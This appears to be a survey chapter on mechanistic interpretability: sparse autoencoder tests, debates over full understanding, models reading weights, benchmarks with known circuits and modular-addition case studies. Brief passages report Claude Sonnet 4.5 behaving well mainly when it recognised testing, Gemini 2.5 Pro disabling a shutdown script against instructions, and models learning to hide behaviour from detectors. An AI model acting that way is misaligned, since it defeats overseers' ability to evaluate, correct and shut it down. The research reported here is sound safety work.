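Google DeepMind's interpretability team had also invested heavily in sparse autoencoders, and in 2025 it tested whether they could do anything useful that simpler methods could not. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues built detectors for harmful requests to the 9-billion-weight version of Gemma 2, one of Google's open models. They trained the detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different sources. Some of the test examples used new jailbreaks (wording meant to get round a model's refusals), and others looked harmful but only asked the model to do something innocuous with the text, such as repeat it in capitals. The team expected detectors built from a few interpretable features to work better on the new sources, because they would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns.

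The opposite happened. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new examples. A detector based on a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. One based on about 20 features fitted them and did well on similar requests, but was clearly worse on the new ones. Further training of the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse when trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations instead of the originals, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

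The autoencoder did help the team find spurious patterns in their data, such as differences in formatting between harmful and harmless requests. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results with simple methods on that kind of task too. Smith and colleagues concluded that the field had probably over-invested in sparse autoencoders.

At the end of 2025, *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* announced a broader change. The team had stopped aiming for complete reverse engineering and would work on specific problems in AI safety, trying simple methods first and measuring progress on tasks with a clear outcome. The team thought it had wasted much of 2024 by judging autoencoders mainly on how accurately and sparsely they rebuilt activations, since nobody knew how accurate an autoencoder had to be before it was useful.

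Its main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in a set of tests, but it had become much better at recognising when someone was testing it. Researchers found a direction associated with that recognition and subtracted it from the activations, which raised the rate of misaligned behaviour from 0% to about 8%. Directions from sparse autoencoders worked no better than ones found by simpler means. Nanda (2025) used the same case to explain the change in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

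Sometimes the team did not need to look inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had disabled a shutdown script to finish a set of maths problems, even when told to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the team told it that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied.

### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the larger goal of full understanding in *an ambitious vision for interpretability*. He compares pragmatic methods to finding a bug by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can show a programmer that several assumptions were wrong at once. He also argues that people who know why a safety method works can better judge whether it will work on future models.

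Gao thinks the field can measure progress towards this goal. A 2022 study of how a small language model picks the right name to complete a sentence found a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500 channels. It left the MLP layers unexplained. His team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and units. They also used a stricter test, replacing everything outside the circuit with its average over general text instead of over examples of the task.

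The comparison makes the newer work look better than it is, as Gao partly acknowledges, because his team trained new models to have few connections instead of explaining an existing one. He guesses that the technique could be extended to existing models. He also concedes that every current method scores zero on the strictest tests the field can devise. His next target is a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018.

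One critic replied in the comments that no person could hold all the detail of an advanced AI system. Answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out any hidden structure in the system that might change the answer, and self-repair makes weaker arguments unreliable too. He added that if ambitious researchers settle for less, it is unclear how they differ from pragmatic ones. A supporter of the ambitious approach argued that pragmatic methods are limited too, because developers who use a detector of bad behaviour to correct a model also give the model an incentive to hide that behaviour from the detector.

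The 2025 results are strong evidence against choosing a sparse autoencoder when labelled examples are available and a probe will do. They are weaker evidence about full understanding, because detecting a known category is what probes are designed to do. The Google DeepMind team still considers autoencoders useful when nobody knows what to look for, and does not want others to abandon ambitious work. But no one has yet produced a complete account of an ordinary language model, and that goal is still far off, since Lindsey and colleagues could explain only a quarter of their prompts.

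### AI models that read weights

A complete account might be more feasible if AI systems did most of the work. On 2 November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could read and write the weights of other networks. It was shown the 17,253 weights of a small network and, without tools, correctly identified the network's game as Breakout. It got all four games right in this test, and all three shapes in a similar test on image generators.

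These successes were easier than they sound. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) points out that the prompt labelled the network's inputs by role, such as "agent" and "obstacles", and that the first layer's weights corresponded directly to squares on the game's grid. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (2026), Goedecke used a few lines of code to plot the size of these weights as a heat map. In Breakout, the player's weights form a horizontal line at the bottom, where the paddle moves.

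The most publicised result concerned Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that tends to get stuck repeating itself. Astra changed 0.016% of the model's weights, which raised the model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 7.9% to 48.1% and cut the share of answers that ran into the length limit from 93% to 33%. Astra wrote Python programs to find the fault rather than reading the numbers directly, as Honnibal (2026) notes in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the edit is equivalent to a form of activation steering, which pushes activations along a chosen direction. Astra had found the direction by comparing short texts with and without repetition.

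In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) sorted the experiments by the strength of their evidence. He rates the Qwen measurements highly, though the edit removed an obstacle and did not add mathematical ability. Astra also identified the copying heads exactly in three small language models, using the method that Elhage and colleagues had published. It was less successful at picking a sycophantic model, one that tends to flatter its users, out of a pair. It failed in all four attempts from the weights alone. After seeing attention patterns on texts it had chosen, it was right for all three pairs, which would happen by chance one time in eight.

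Astra also wrote networks that played simple games well. This is closer to programming than to reverse engineering, because Astra designed a strategy and then translated it into weights. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) found that models could write a game strategy as ordinary code before they could write it as weights.

### What weights reveal without the data

*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) tested Astra much more systematically. Its benchmark, WEBench, has 210 tasks that involve building, changing or analysing small networks. Astra could write programs to analyse the weights, but it could not train anything and could run a network at most 50 times. Astra passed 1,218 of the 1,461 scored instances, or 83%.

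| What settles the right answer | Example | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| The weights alone | Find when the outputs of a counting network repeat | 448 of 448 (100%) |
| The weights and a stated statistical model | Adapt a classifier to a sensor that distorts its readings | 256 of 271 (94%) |
| Behaviour on real data that Astra did not receive | Combine the breeds in a pet classifier into larger classes | 514 of 742 (69%) |

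In the counting task, a network of about 20 units contains six counters, and its outputs may take more than 10¹³ steps to repeat, but one run covers only 1,024 steps. Astra read each counter's period from the weights and used the Chinese remainder theorem to find when the counters' conditions hold together. For example, if a counter with period 7 must be at 3 and another with period 11 must be at 5, both conditions first hold at step 38. Astra solved all 20 instances without running the network, and people can check its reasoning line by line.

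The pet classifier shows how Astra failed when real data mattered. Astra had to rewrite the final layer so that it sorted photographs into ten pairs of look-alike breeds instead of 20 single breeds. In all ten instances it roughly averaged the weights of the two breeds, and all ten failed. Suppose a photograph of the first breed produces features (3, 1), and the weights are (3, 1) for that breed and (0, 4) for the other. The original weights give the first breed a score of 10 and the second a score of 4. The averaged weights give the pair a score of only 7, so it loses to a rival class that scores 8. Taking the larger of each pair of weights gives (3, 4) and a score of 13. This rule worked on eight of the ten networks. Astra found it by itself after the researchers mentioned that the features are never negative.

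Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani counted a miss as a failure only if someone had demonstrated a permitted solution for that instance, so the 228 failures in the bottom row cannot mark the limit of what weights contain. Counting the 149 other misses they left out would lower the overall pass rate to 76%. They also gave seven other models 30 instances from the tasks where Astra had done worst. Fifteen of these depended on unseen photographs. Astra had passed one of the 15, while its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 14. Choosing instances that Astra had mostly failed exaggerates the improvement, but the 14 passes show that the task files and a few runs were enough to solve those instances.

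Weights can preserve information about the training data. In one task, Astra had to adapt a classifier to photographs with some colour values missing, without seeing any photographs. One layer of the classifier had stored how much the output of each of its 96 filters varied during training. Astra used these numbers to work out how the colours in the photographs were related, then estimated the missing values. It passed 49 of 50 instances of the task.

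The weights don't determine which inputs the network will receive. After its training step, the four-weight network has a bend at x = −0.375. If every real input lies above that point, an engineer can remove the ReLU without changing any output that matters, but if some lie below it, the simplified network will be wrong on those inputs. In the failures that Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani examined closely, Astra had made this kind of assumption about the inputs and either left it untested or tested it on unsuitable examples. When the answer depended on unseen data, Astra failed 41% of the instances in which it never ran the network and 20% of those in which it did, although the tasks in the two groups also differed.

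The trained networks in WEBench have at most about 400,000 weights, and none is a language model. Scale therefore cannot explain the failures, but the successes may not carry over to larger networks. The researchers used a program to write many of the perfectly solved networks instead of training them, so these networks contained an exact algorithm to find. A large language model may contain few such exact algorithms, and its inputs include almost anything people write.

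## Testing whether a reverse-engineered explanation is right

An explanation of how a system works can fit the measurements and still be wrong. One way to find out how easily this happens is to try reverse-engineering methods on a system that people already understand. Jonas and Kording (2017) did this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* with the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and game consoles. Its designers understood it at every level. Transistors form logic gates, the gates form adders and registers (small stores for numbers), and these carry out instructions from memory.

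Another team had photographed the chip and reconstructed its wiring, so Jonas and Kording had an exact simulation of its 3,510 transistors that could run *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They treated the chip as a brain and the games as its behaviours, and applied the standard methods of neuroscience.

### Donkey Kong transistors

Neuroscientists often study a brain area by finding out what an animal can no longer do without it. Jonas and Kording jammed each transistor in the "on" state, one at a time, and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game. Jamming a transistor had no effect in 1,565 cases and stopped all three games in 1,560. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two games, and 186 for only one.

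No transistor on the chip is devoted to a game, although the last group could be mistaken for special *Donkey Kong* transistors. Suppose *Donkey Kong* is the only one of the games that subtracts one number from another while starting up. Jamming a transistor needed for subtraction would then stop that game alone, although any other program that subtracts would fail too. The experiment correctly identified which parts were necessary, but the obvious interpretation of what they do was wrong.

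Recording the chip's activity was misleading too. Some transistors switched on most often at a particular screen brightness, much as some neurons respond to particular sights, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording displayed was directly involved in setting brightness. The average activity of a region had rhythms like those of a brain, but these were only by-products of the computation. A statistical method for inferring which regions influence each other correctly identified some links and missed others. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six components, some matched the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory, but this revealed little about how the chip processes information.

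In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski objected that brains differ too much from chips for the comparison to be fair. Brain circuits change with learning and can compensate for one another. Jonas and Kording answer that most of the differences should make the chip easier to understand, because it is deterministic, has one type of transistor and is open to any experiment.

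A more useful reply is that better experiments would have worked. Jonas and Kording largely agree. They say lesions would have been more informative if the experiments had controlled which code the chip was running, and that a theory would have helped most, because someone who knows that processors contain adders can look for one. Neuro4ML, a set of course notes, suggests studying only the moments when a player tries to move left, and disabling several transistors at once. Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, proposes stimulating a single transistor until its behaviour is clear, doing the same for gates and adders, and then using the wiring diagram to work out how they fit together. This might well work for the chip, but Benster concedes that nobody knows what the brain's modules are or whether it has this kind of hierarchy.

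*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that people who study AI systems are repeating the mistake by using probes and activation patching without a prior theory of which structures do what. The criticism fits probes better than patching. Patching between the Dallas and Oakland prompts compares two runs that differ in one respect, which isolates a computation much as Jonas and Kording recommend. But the researcher still has to work out what the patched part does, and the interpretation of the game-specific transistors went wrong at that step.

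Accuracy is not enough either, because the exact simulation of the chip was accurate but did not explain it. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021), a response to the study, requires a summary that is accurate and concise.

### Networks with a known answer

Researchers can also build networks whose workings they know. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns short, readable programs, written in a language called RASP, into the weights of a transformer. RASP's basic operations correspond to those of a transformer, so researchers know which attention heads and MLP layers carry out each step. They can then check whether a method for finding circuits picks out the right parts.

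Compiled networks make this test too easy because most of their weights and activations are zero and they have no superposition. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports a perfect score on all four of its compiled tasks, including reversing and sorting a list. But an attention component counted as part of the true circuit if it contributed anything substantial to the network's running lists of numbers. Nearly every component in an ordinary network does that, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the method would work there.

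*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) made the test more realistic by training new transformers to follow the compiled algorithms. Suppose the algorithm adds 1 to a number and then doubles the result. With an input of 3, the first step gives 4 and the output is 8. With an input of 5, the first step gives 6. Copying that 6 into the run on 3 should change the output to 12. Training penalises the network unless copying the activations of the part assigned to the first step has the same effect. It also penalises the network if copying the activations of any unassigned part changes the output from 8. Without this second penalty, the network could do some of the work in parts that the known circuit leaves out.

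Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the collection's 86 transformers to compare five methods. One was ACDC, which goes through a network's connections and removes those that make little difference to the output. It clearly did better than a method that learns which parts to keep, although an earlier comparison without known answers had been inconclusive. A fast approximation called edge attribution patching did poorly, but a refined version of it was a strong competitor to ACDC.

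Each of these networks performs only one task and has too few features to show superposition. A method that works on them may not work on a language model. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) extends the collection to train a program that locates circuits, with 25 cases for development and 16 held back for testing. It also relies on artificial cases, on the grounds that there is no established way to obtain unique or provably correct circuits for real transformers.

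### Autoencoders on untrained networks

Another check is to apply a method to a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of Pythia models, which are open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They did the same with copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size.

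Heap and colleagues then used a common automated test of whether an autoencoder's entries are interpretable. A language model reads texts that activate an entry and writes a description of what the entry responds to. It is then given texts with some tokens marked and uses the description to judge whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the entry. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

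In many settings, especially with the larger models, entries from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones. As a control, Heap and colleagues also fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, and the scores fell to near chance. The test can detect a complete lack of structure, but it often can't distinguish what a network has learned from structure already in the text.

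A random network can pass because it still treats each occurrence of a word similarly. An entry that responds only to the word "serendipitous" is easy to describe, even though the network has computed nothing interesting. Heap and colleagues found that trained and random networks do differ in how widely an entry's activity is spread over different tokens. They measured this spread as entropy, which is 0 bits if all the activity falls on one token and 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight. In trained models the entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract. It tended to be lower in random models and did not rise in this way.

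Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial activations with known features in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They made each activation by adding about 20 of 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space, and gave the autoencoders the correct number of entries. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%. The recovered features were mostly the most common ones.

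Korznikov and colleagues then used real language models to compare ordinary autoencoders with versions that had some components fixed at random values or kept close to their random starting values.

| Test | Ordinary autoencoders | Partly random versions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the rebuilt activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Picking out a concept with a few entries | 0.72 | 0.69 |
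| Making targeted changes to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row matters most because researchers usually treat a successful intervention as stronger evidence than a plausible description. It shows that a direction can be useful for changing a model's output without being a feature the model uses. The partly random versions still learned in part, since one let each direction turn by up to 37 degrees from its random start, and the remaining components learned in every version. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that ordinary autoencoders also train lazily, with directions that stay near their starting values. Their results show that high scores don't prove that an autoencoder has found a model's own features, though an individual feature may still be genuine.

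### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even if a proposed circuit passes every test, other explanations may pass too. For example, a gate on a chip that outputs a high voltage only when both inputs are high computes AND if high voltage means "true", but OR if low voltage does. No measurement of the voltages can show which reading is right.

Researchers call this problem non-identifiability. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Méloux and colleagues checked every candidate explanation of some toy networks. They found that several circuits, interpretations and ways of matching an algorithm to a network could satisfy the field's usual criteria at once. Networks trained on modular addition (addition on a clock face) raise the same question about rival algorithms.

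Redundancy is one reason researchers can find different circuits for the same behaviour. Suppose a behaviour survives as long as part A works, or parts B and C both work. If a researcher pruning the network tries A first, A can be removed, but B and C must then stay. If the researcher tries B first, B and C can both be removed, leaving only A. Either circuit is sufficient for the behaviour, and only the order of pruning determines which one the researcher finds.

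Makou and colleagues looked for this in real language models, using a task in which the model continues a repeated sequence. They sorted tokens into four bands by how often they occur in the models' training text, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They then ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, which have 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, and obtained 75 circuits.

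Makou and colleagues conclude that ACDC was picking from a set of interchangeable circuits. The models had seemed to use separate mechanisms for rare and common tokens, because the circuits for rare tokens were larger and contained different connections. But connections found for only one frequency band also improved performance on the others, and in every model except the smallest, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated runs on the same band also gave different circuits.

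This negative result would mean little if their tests could not detect separate mechanisms, so they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt when given one cue and to answer from memory when given another. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different parts for the two rules, and the same tests detected the difference. The tests on the Pythia models could still have missed very small effects or specialisation inside a single component.

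The team also found a flaw in how most researchers evaluate circuits. These researchers typically keep every outgoing connection from each part of the circuit, including connections that the circuit leaves out. This raised the measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the chosen connections.

How much rival circuits matter depends on what the explanation is for. Any of the interchangeable circuits may be enough for a researcher who only wants to know how a model copies, but finding one is not enough to remove a dangerous behaviour, because disabling it would leave the others working. Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. This identifies the stable part of the mechanism but may miss a backup circuit.

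### How hard it is to find the smallest circuit

One obvious way to choose between rival circuits is to prefer the smallest. But a network with 300 parts has 2³⁰⁰ possible circuits, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so nobody can try them all. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked whether a cleverer method could avoid this search in plain layered networks without attention.

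If P and NP are different, as most computer scientists believe, any method that always answers certain questions about a network correctly must take impractically long on some large networks. One such question is which smallest set of units is sufficient for a behaviour. Accepting an approximate answer does not remove the difficulty in general. For mathematical models of neural circuits, *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) proves that it is hard even to find a sufficient set within a logarithmic factor of the smallest size. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, argue that computational hardness would remain even if researchers overcame the other obstacles to understanding a brain from its circuits.

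More modest questions can be easy. Suppose a researcher wants a sufficient circuit with at least one part it cannot lose. The researcher lists the parts in any order and imagines adding them one by one. The behaviour is absent with no parts and present with all of them, so it must appear at some step. The researcher can find such a step among 1,024 parts in ten tests by testing the halfway point and then repeatedly halving the remaining range. The parts added up to and including that step form the circuit. The last one added is essential to it, though many of the others may be useless.

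Practical methods take shortcuts like this and can miss the smallest circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) develops searches with provable guarantees, and it proves that its own greedy search, which prunes one part at a time, can do so. In the example above, such a search misses the one-part circuit if it removes A first.

These theorems concern the worst case. Proofs of this kind typically construct a network that encodes a difficult logic puzzle, so that finding the network's smallest circuit would solve the puzzle. Trained networks may look nothing like these constructions. Engineers routinely solve large practical cases of the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an intractable puzzle, because those cases have structure that a program can exploit. Trained networks may have helpful structure too, but nobody has proved that they do. The theorems rule out an efficient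 method guaranteed to work on every network, but only experiments, such as tests on networks with known circuits, can show how often a shortcut works.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Evaluating a proposed explanation can be easier than finding the best one. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turn an explanation into a proof that a network's accuracy is at least a certain figure. The proof combines a calculation that produces a number from the weights with a theorem that this number can never exceed the network's true accuracy. Running the network on every possible input proves its exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works, but such a proof is extremely long. A good explanation should make the proof shorter without lowering the guaranteed accuracy too much.

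They tried this on 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layers. Each transformer received four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and had to output the largest. On average, the transformers were right on 99.92% of the about 16.8 million (64⁴) possible inputs.

In this algorithm, the head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.44. For the input 60, 59, 12, 30, the 60 gets about 77% of the weight and the 59 about 23%, and copying makes 60 the most likely output. Even if the other three numbers are all 59, the 60 gets about 53%.

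Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that use this explanation to different degrees. The table gives average results for four of them.

| Proof | What it uses | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about the network's insides | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | The separate roles of attention and copying | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.31% |
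| Sub-cubic | Also that attention depends mainly on a number's size | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without one refinement | The same | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |

The cubic proof requires checking only inputs with at most three different numbers. Attention takes a weighted average, so if the network is right on the relevant simpler inputs, it must also be right on inputs that mix their numbers. To cover the input 12, 60, 30, 45, for example, it is enough to check inputs made from 60, 45 and 12 and inputs made from 60, 45 and 30. This cuts the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points.

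The shorter proofs guarantee less accuracy because they assume the worst case for each part separately. Suppose two parts of a network contribute 10 and 0 to the right answer when the last number is odd, and 0 and 10 when it is even. Their total is always 10, but adding the worst case for each gives 0. The refinement missing from the last row of the table keeps such related contributions together, which doubles the guaranteed accuracy without noticeably lengthening the proof.

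The results also suggest that a more faithful explanation gives a better guarantee. Some of the short proofs replace the table of attention scores with its single strongest pattern, in which larger numbers receive more attention. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks in which this pattern was more dominant. *Evaluating Explanations* therefore recommends using compact proofs to grade the accuracy and simplicity of causal explanations from any source. However, an explanation that is correct about the main mechanism may still get a low grade, because the small effects it leaves out can weaken the guarantee.

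Those small effects are the main obstacle to scaling. If 100 errors of size 0.01 have random signs, they typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof that doesn't use information about their signs must allow for a total of 1. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the four tables of weights behind the attention scores separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became worthless. Larger models have many more layers in which such errors can compound. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why the errors cancel. They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with arguments about how errors typically behave, which would give up the certainty of a proof.

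## A worked case: networks trained on modular addition

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. With a modulus of 113, 100 + 50 is 37. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of inputs for this modulus, so researchers can test a network on all of them. Both reverse engineers and theorists have closely studied small networks trained on this task.

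In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the questions. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so its input didn't show that 5 comes after 4. It soon answered all the training questions correctly but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), its accuracy on the others rose sharply to almost 100%. Power and colleagues first reported this kind of delayed generalisation, called grokking, in 2022. The late improvement was surprising because the training loss was already close to zero, so the network seemed to have nothing more to learn.

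### Adding numbers by adding angles

Nanda and colleagues found that the network treats numbers as angles. Suppose the modulus is 7, and space the numbers 0 to 6 evenly round a circle, 51.4 degrees apart. The network represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle. To add two numbers with angles A and B, it uses two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

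sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For 5 + 4, the angles are 257.1 and 205.7 degrees. The cosine and sine are −0.22 and −0.97 for 5, and −0.90 and −0.43 for 4. The identities give −0.22 and 0.97 for the sum, which are the cosine and sine of 102.9 degrees. That is the angle for 2, the remainder when 9 is divided by 7.

The network then scores each possible answer as cos(A + B − C), where C is the answer's angle. The score is highest when C matches the sum. The network does this on several circles at once. On a circle of frequency k, each step from one number to the next covers k times the original angle. The scores for 5 + 4 are as follows.

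| Possible answer | 2 (correct) | 1 or 3 | 0 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 |
| Frequency 3 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 |
| Total | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a single circle is imprecise because answers close to the right one also score highly. With a modulus of 113 and a frequency of 1, the right answer scores 1 and its two neighbours score 0.998. Adding the scores from several frequencies helps because the right answer gets the top score at every frequency, while the scores for wrong answers partly cancel. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If these counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its two neighbours −1.97.

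The first clue was that the network's activations rose and fell periodically as the input numbers changed. Nanda and colleagues used a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, to find the waves involved. Five cosine waves accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Of the 512 units in the MLP layer, 433 each depended mainly on a single frequency.

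They then found that removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores increased the loss substantially, while removing everything except those five reduced it by 70%, as one would expect if the rest were noise. When they removed the directions for all five frequencies from the MLP layer's output, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 the network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

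### What happened before the network generalised

Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could look for the algorithm earlier in training. They defined two progress measures, which track a hidden change before it affects performance. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept, so it falls as the algorithm forms. Excluded loss is the loss on the training questions with those frequencies removed. It stays low while the network relies on memorised answers and rises as the network starts to depend on the algorithm.

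| Phase | Epochs | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Training loss and excluded loss fell, while restricted loss and test loss stayed high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while training loss and test loss stayed flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Test loss dropped suddenly and the weights shrank sharply |

So the algorithm grew gradually, and the sudden improvement came when the network lost its memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues attribute this loss to weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step and so favours the trigonometric algorithm, because it needs smaller weights than memorisation does. Their networks never grokked without weight decay or some other regularisation. With enough training data, the delay between memorising and generalising disappeared.

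Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation, because *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) reports grokking in a two-layer network under plain gradient descent with no explicit regularisation. But the idea that two solutions compete has other support. According to Barez and colleagues, Varma and colleagues used it in 2023 to predict two new effects and then observed both. In ungrokking, a network that has generalised goes back to memorising, and in semi-grokking, the delayed improvement is only partial.

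Researchers have to reverse-engineer the fully trained network before they know which frequencies the progress measures should track. Nanda and colleagues also could not predict when grokking would happen.

### A second algorithm for the same task

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks with a modulus of 59. A standard one-layer transformer used the algorithm above, which they called the Clock. A version whose attention always gave both numbers the same weight used a different algorithm, the Pizza.

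The Clock has to multiply the cosine of one number by the cosine of the other, which attention makes possible. With fixed attention, the network can only add the two points on the circle before passing them on, which is equivalent to finding the point midway between them. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre. With a modulus of 7, for example, 5 and 4, 6 and 3, and 0 and 2 all add up to 2, and their midpoints share a line. The MLP layer can work out which line the midpoint is on from absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). The score for an answer with angle C is then approximately

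|cos((A − B)/2)| × cos(A + B − C)

The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, and the second is the Clock's score. The Pizza therefore gives the correct answer a lower score when the two numbers are far apart on the circle. On a circle of frequency 1, it gives the correct answer 0.90 for 5 + 4 but 0.22 for 6 + 3, whereas the Clock gives it 1 both times.

Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the algorithms apart. They isolated individual circles in the fixed-attention network and found that the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. This network got 33% of the questions right with its main circle alone and 91% with three circles. The standard transformer got all of them right with three.

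As Zhong and colleagues gradually allowed attention to vary, networks switched from the Pizza to the Clock, and wider networks switched later. Some appeared to combine the two. Many used neither, since only 34% of the one-layer transformers and at most 12% of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in clean circles. The others placed numbers along lines or more complicated curves, most of which Zhong and colleagues did not explain. So a complete account of one network may not apply to another that does the same task equally well.

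*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a more abstract algorithm that covers both the Clock and the Pizza. Someone who wants to change a particular network still needs to know which of the two it uses.

### The dispute over permutation networks

Modular addition is an example of a group, a collection of operations that can be combined and undone. The 120 ways of rearranging five cards form another. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks with one hidden layer to find the single rearrangement that has the same effect as two in succession.

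Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the networks multiply matrices. Mathematicians can represent each rearrangement by a matrix so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to doing one rearrangement after the other. There are several such systems, called representations. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, which gives the Clock. In the main network they studied, the patterns predicted from two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the scores. Which representations a network learned varied with its random start.

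In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case of multiplying by 1 or −1. In their account, most units check simple facts about where cards end up. Suppose a unit checks whether the card in place 1 moves to place 5. One input number encodes the place where the first rearrangement sends that card, and the other encodes the place whose card the second rearrangement moves to place 5. The two numbers cancel exactly when these places are the same. Twenty-five facts of this kind, one for each starting place and destination, are enough to identify any rearrangement. The rearrangements that share any one of these facts form a coset.

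Stander and colleagues tested this account on 128 networks. Reversing the sign of both inputs to the hidden units should preserve the cancellation between pairs, while reversing only one should ruin it. Accuracy stayed at 100% in the first case and fell to 0% in the second. A ReLU outputs zero for any negative total, so replacing it with the absolute value should reduce the loss. The average loss fell from about two millionths to less than one trillionth.

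In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) ran the same tests on a network for which the coset explanation could not be correct. The results went in the same direction, so the earlier successful interventions did not settle whether that explanation was right. The team also found that the network learns a small set of vectors that the matrices only permute among themselves, a structure both earlier teams had missed. In the most common case, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one for each card. This explains why each unit draws on a single representation and why its inputs take the same value across a coset.

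It also explained why the networks trained by Chughtai and colleagues learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another. The smallest suitable set has five vectors for the more common representation and ten for the other. The circuit needs a unit for every ordered pair of vectors, so the more common representation requires at least 25 units and the other at least 100.

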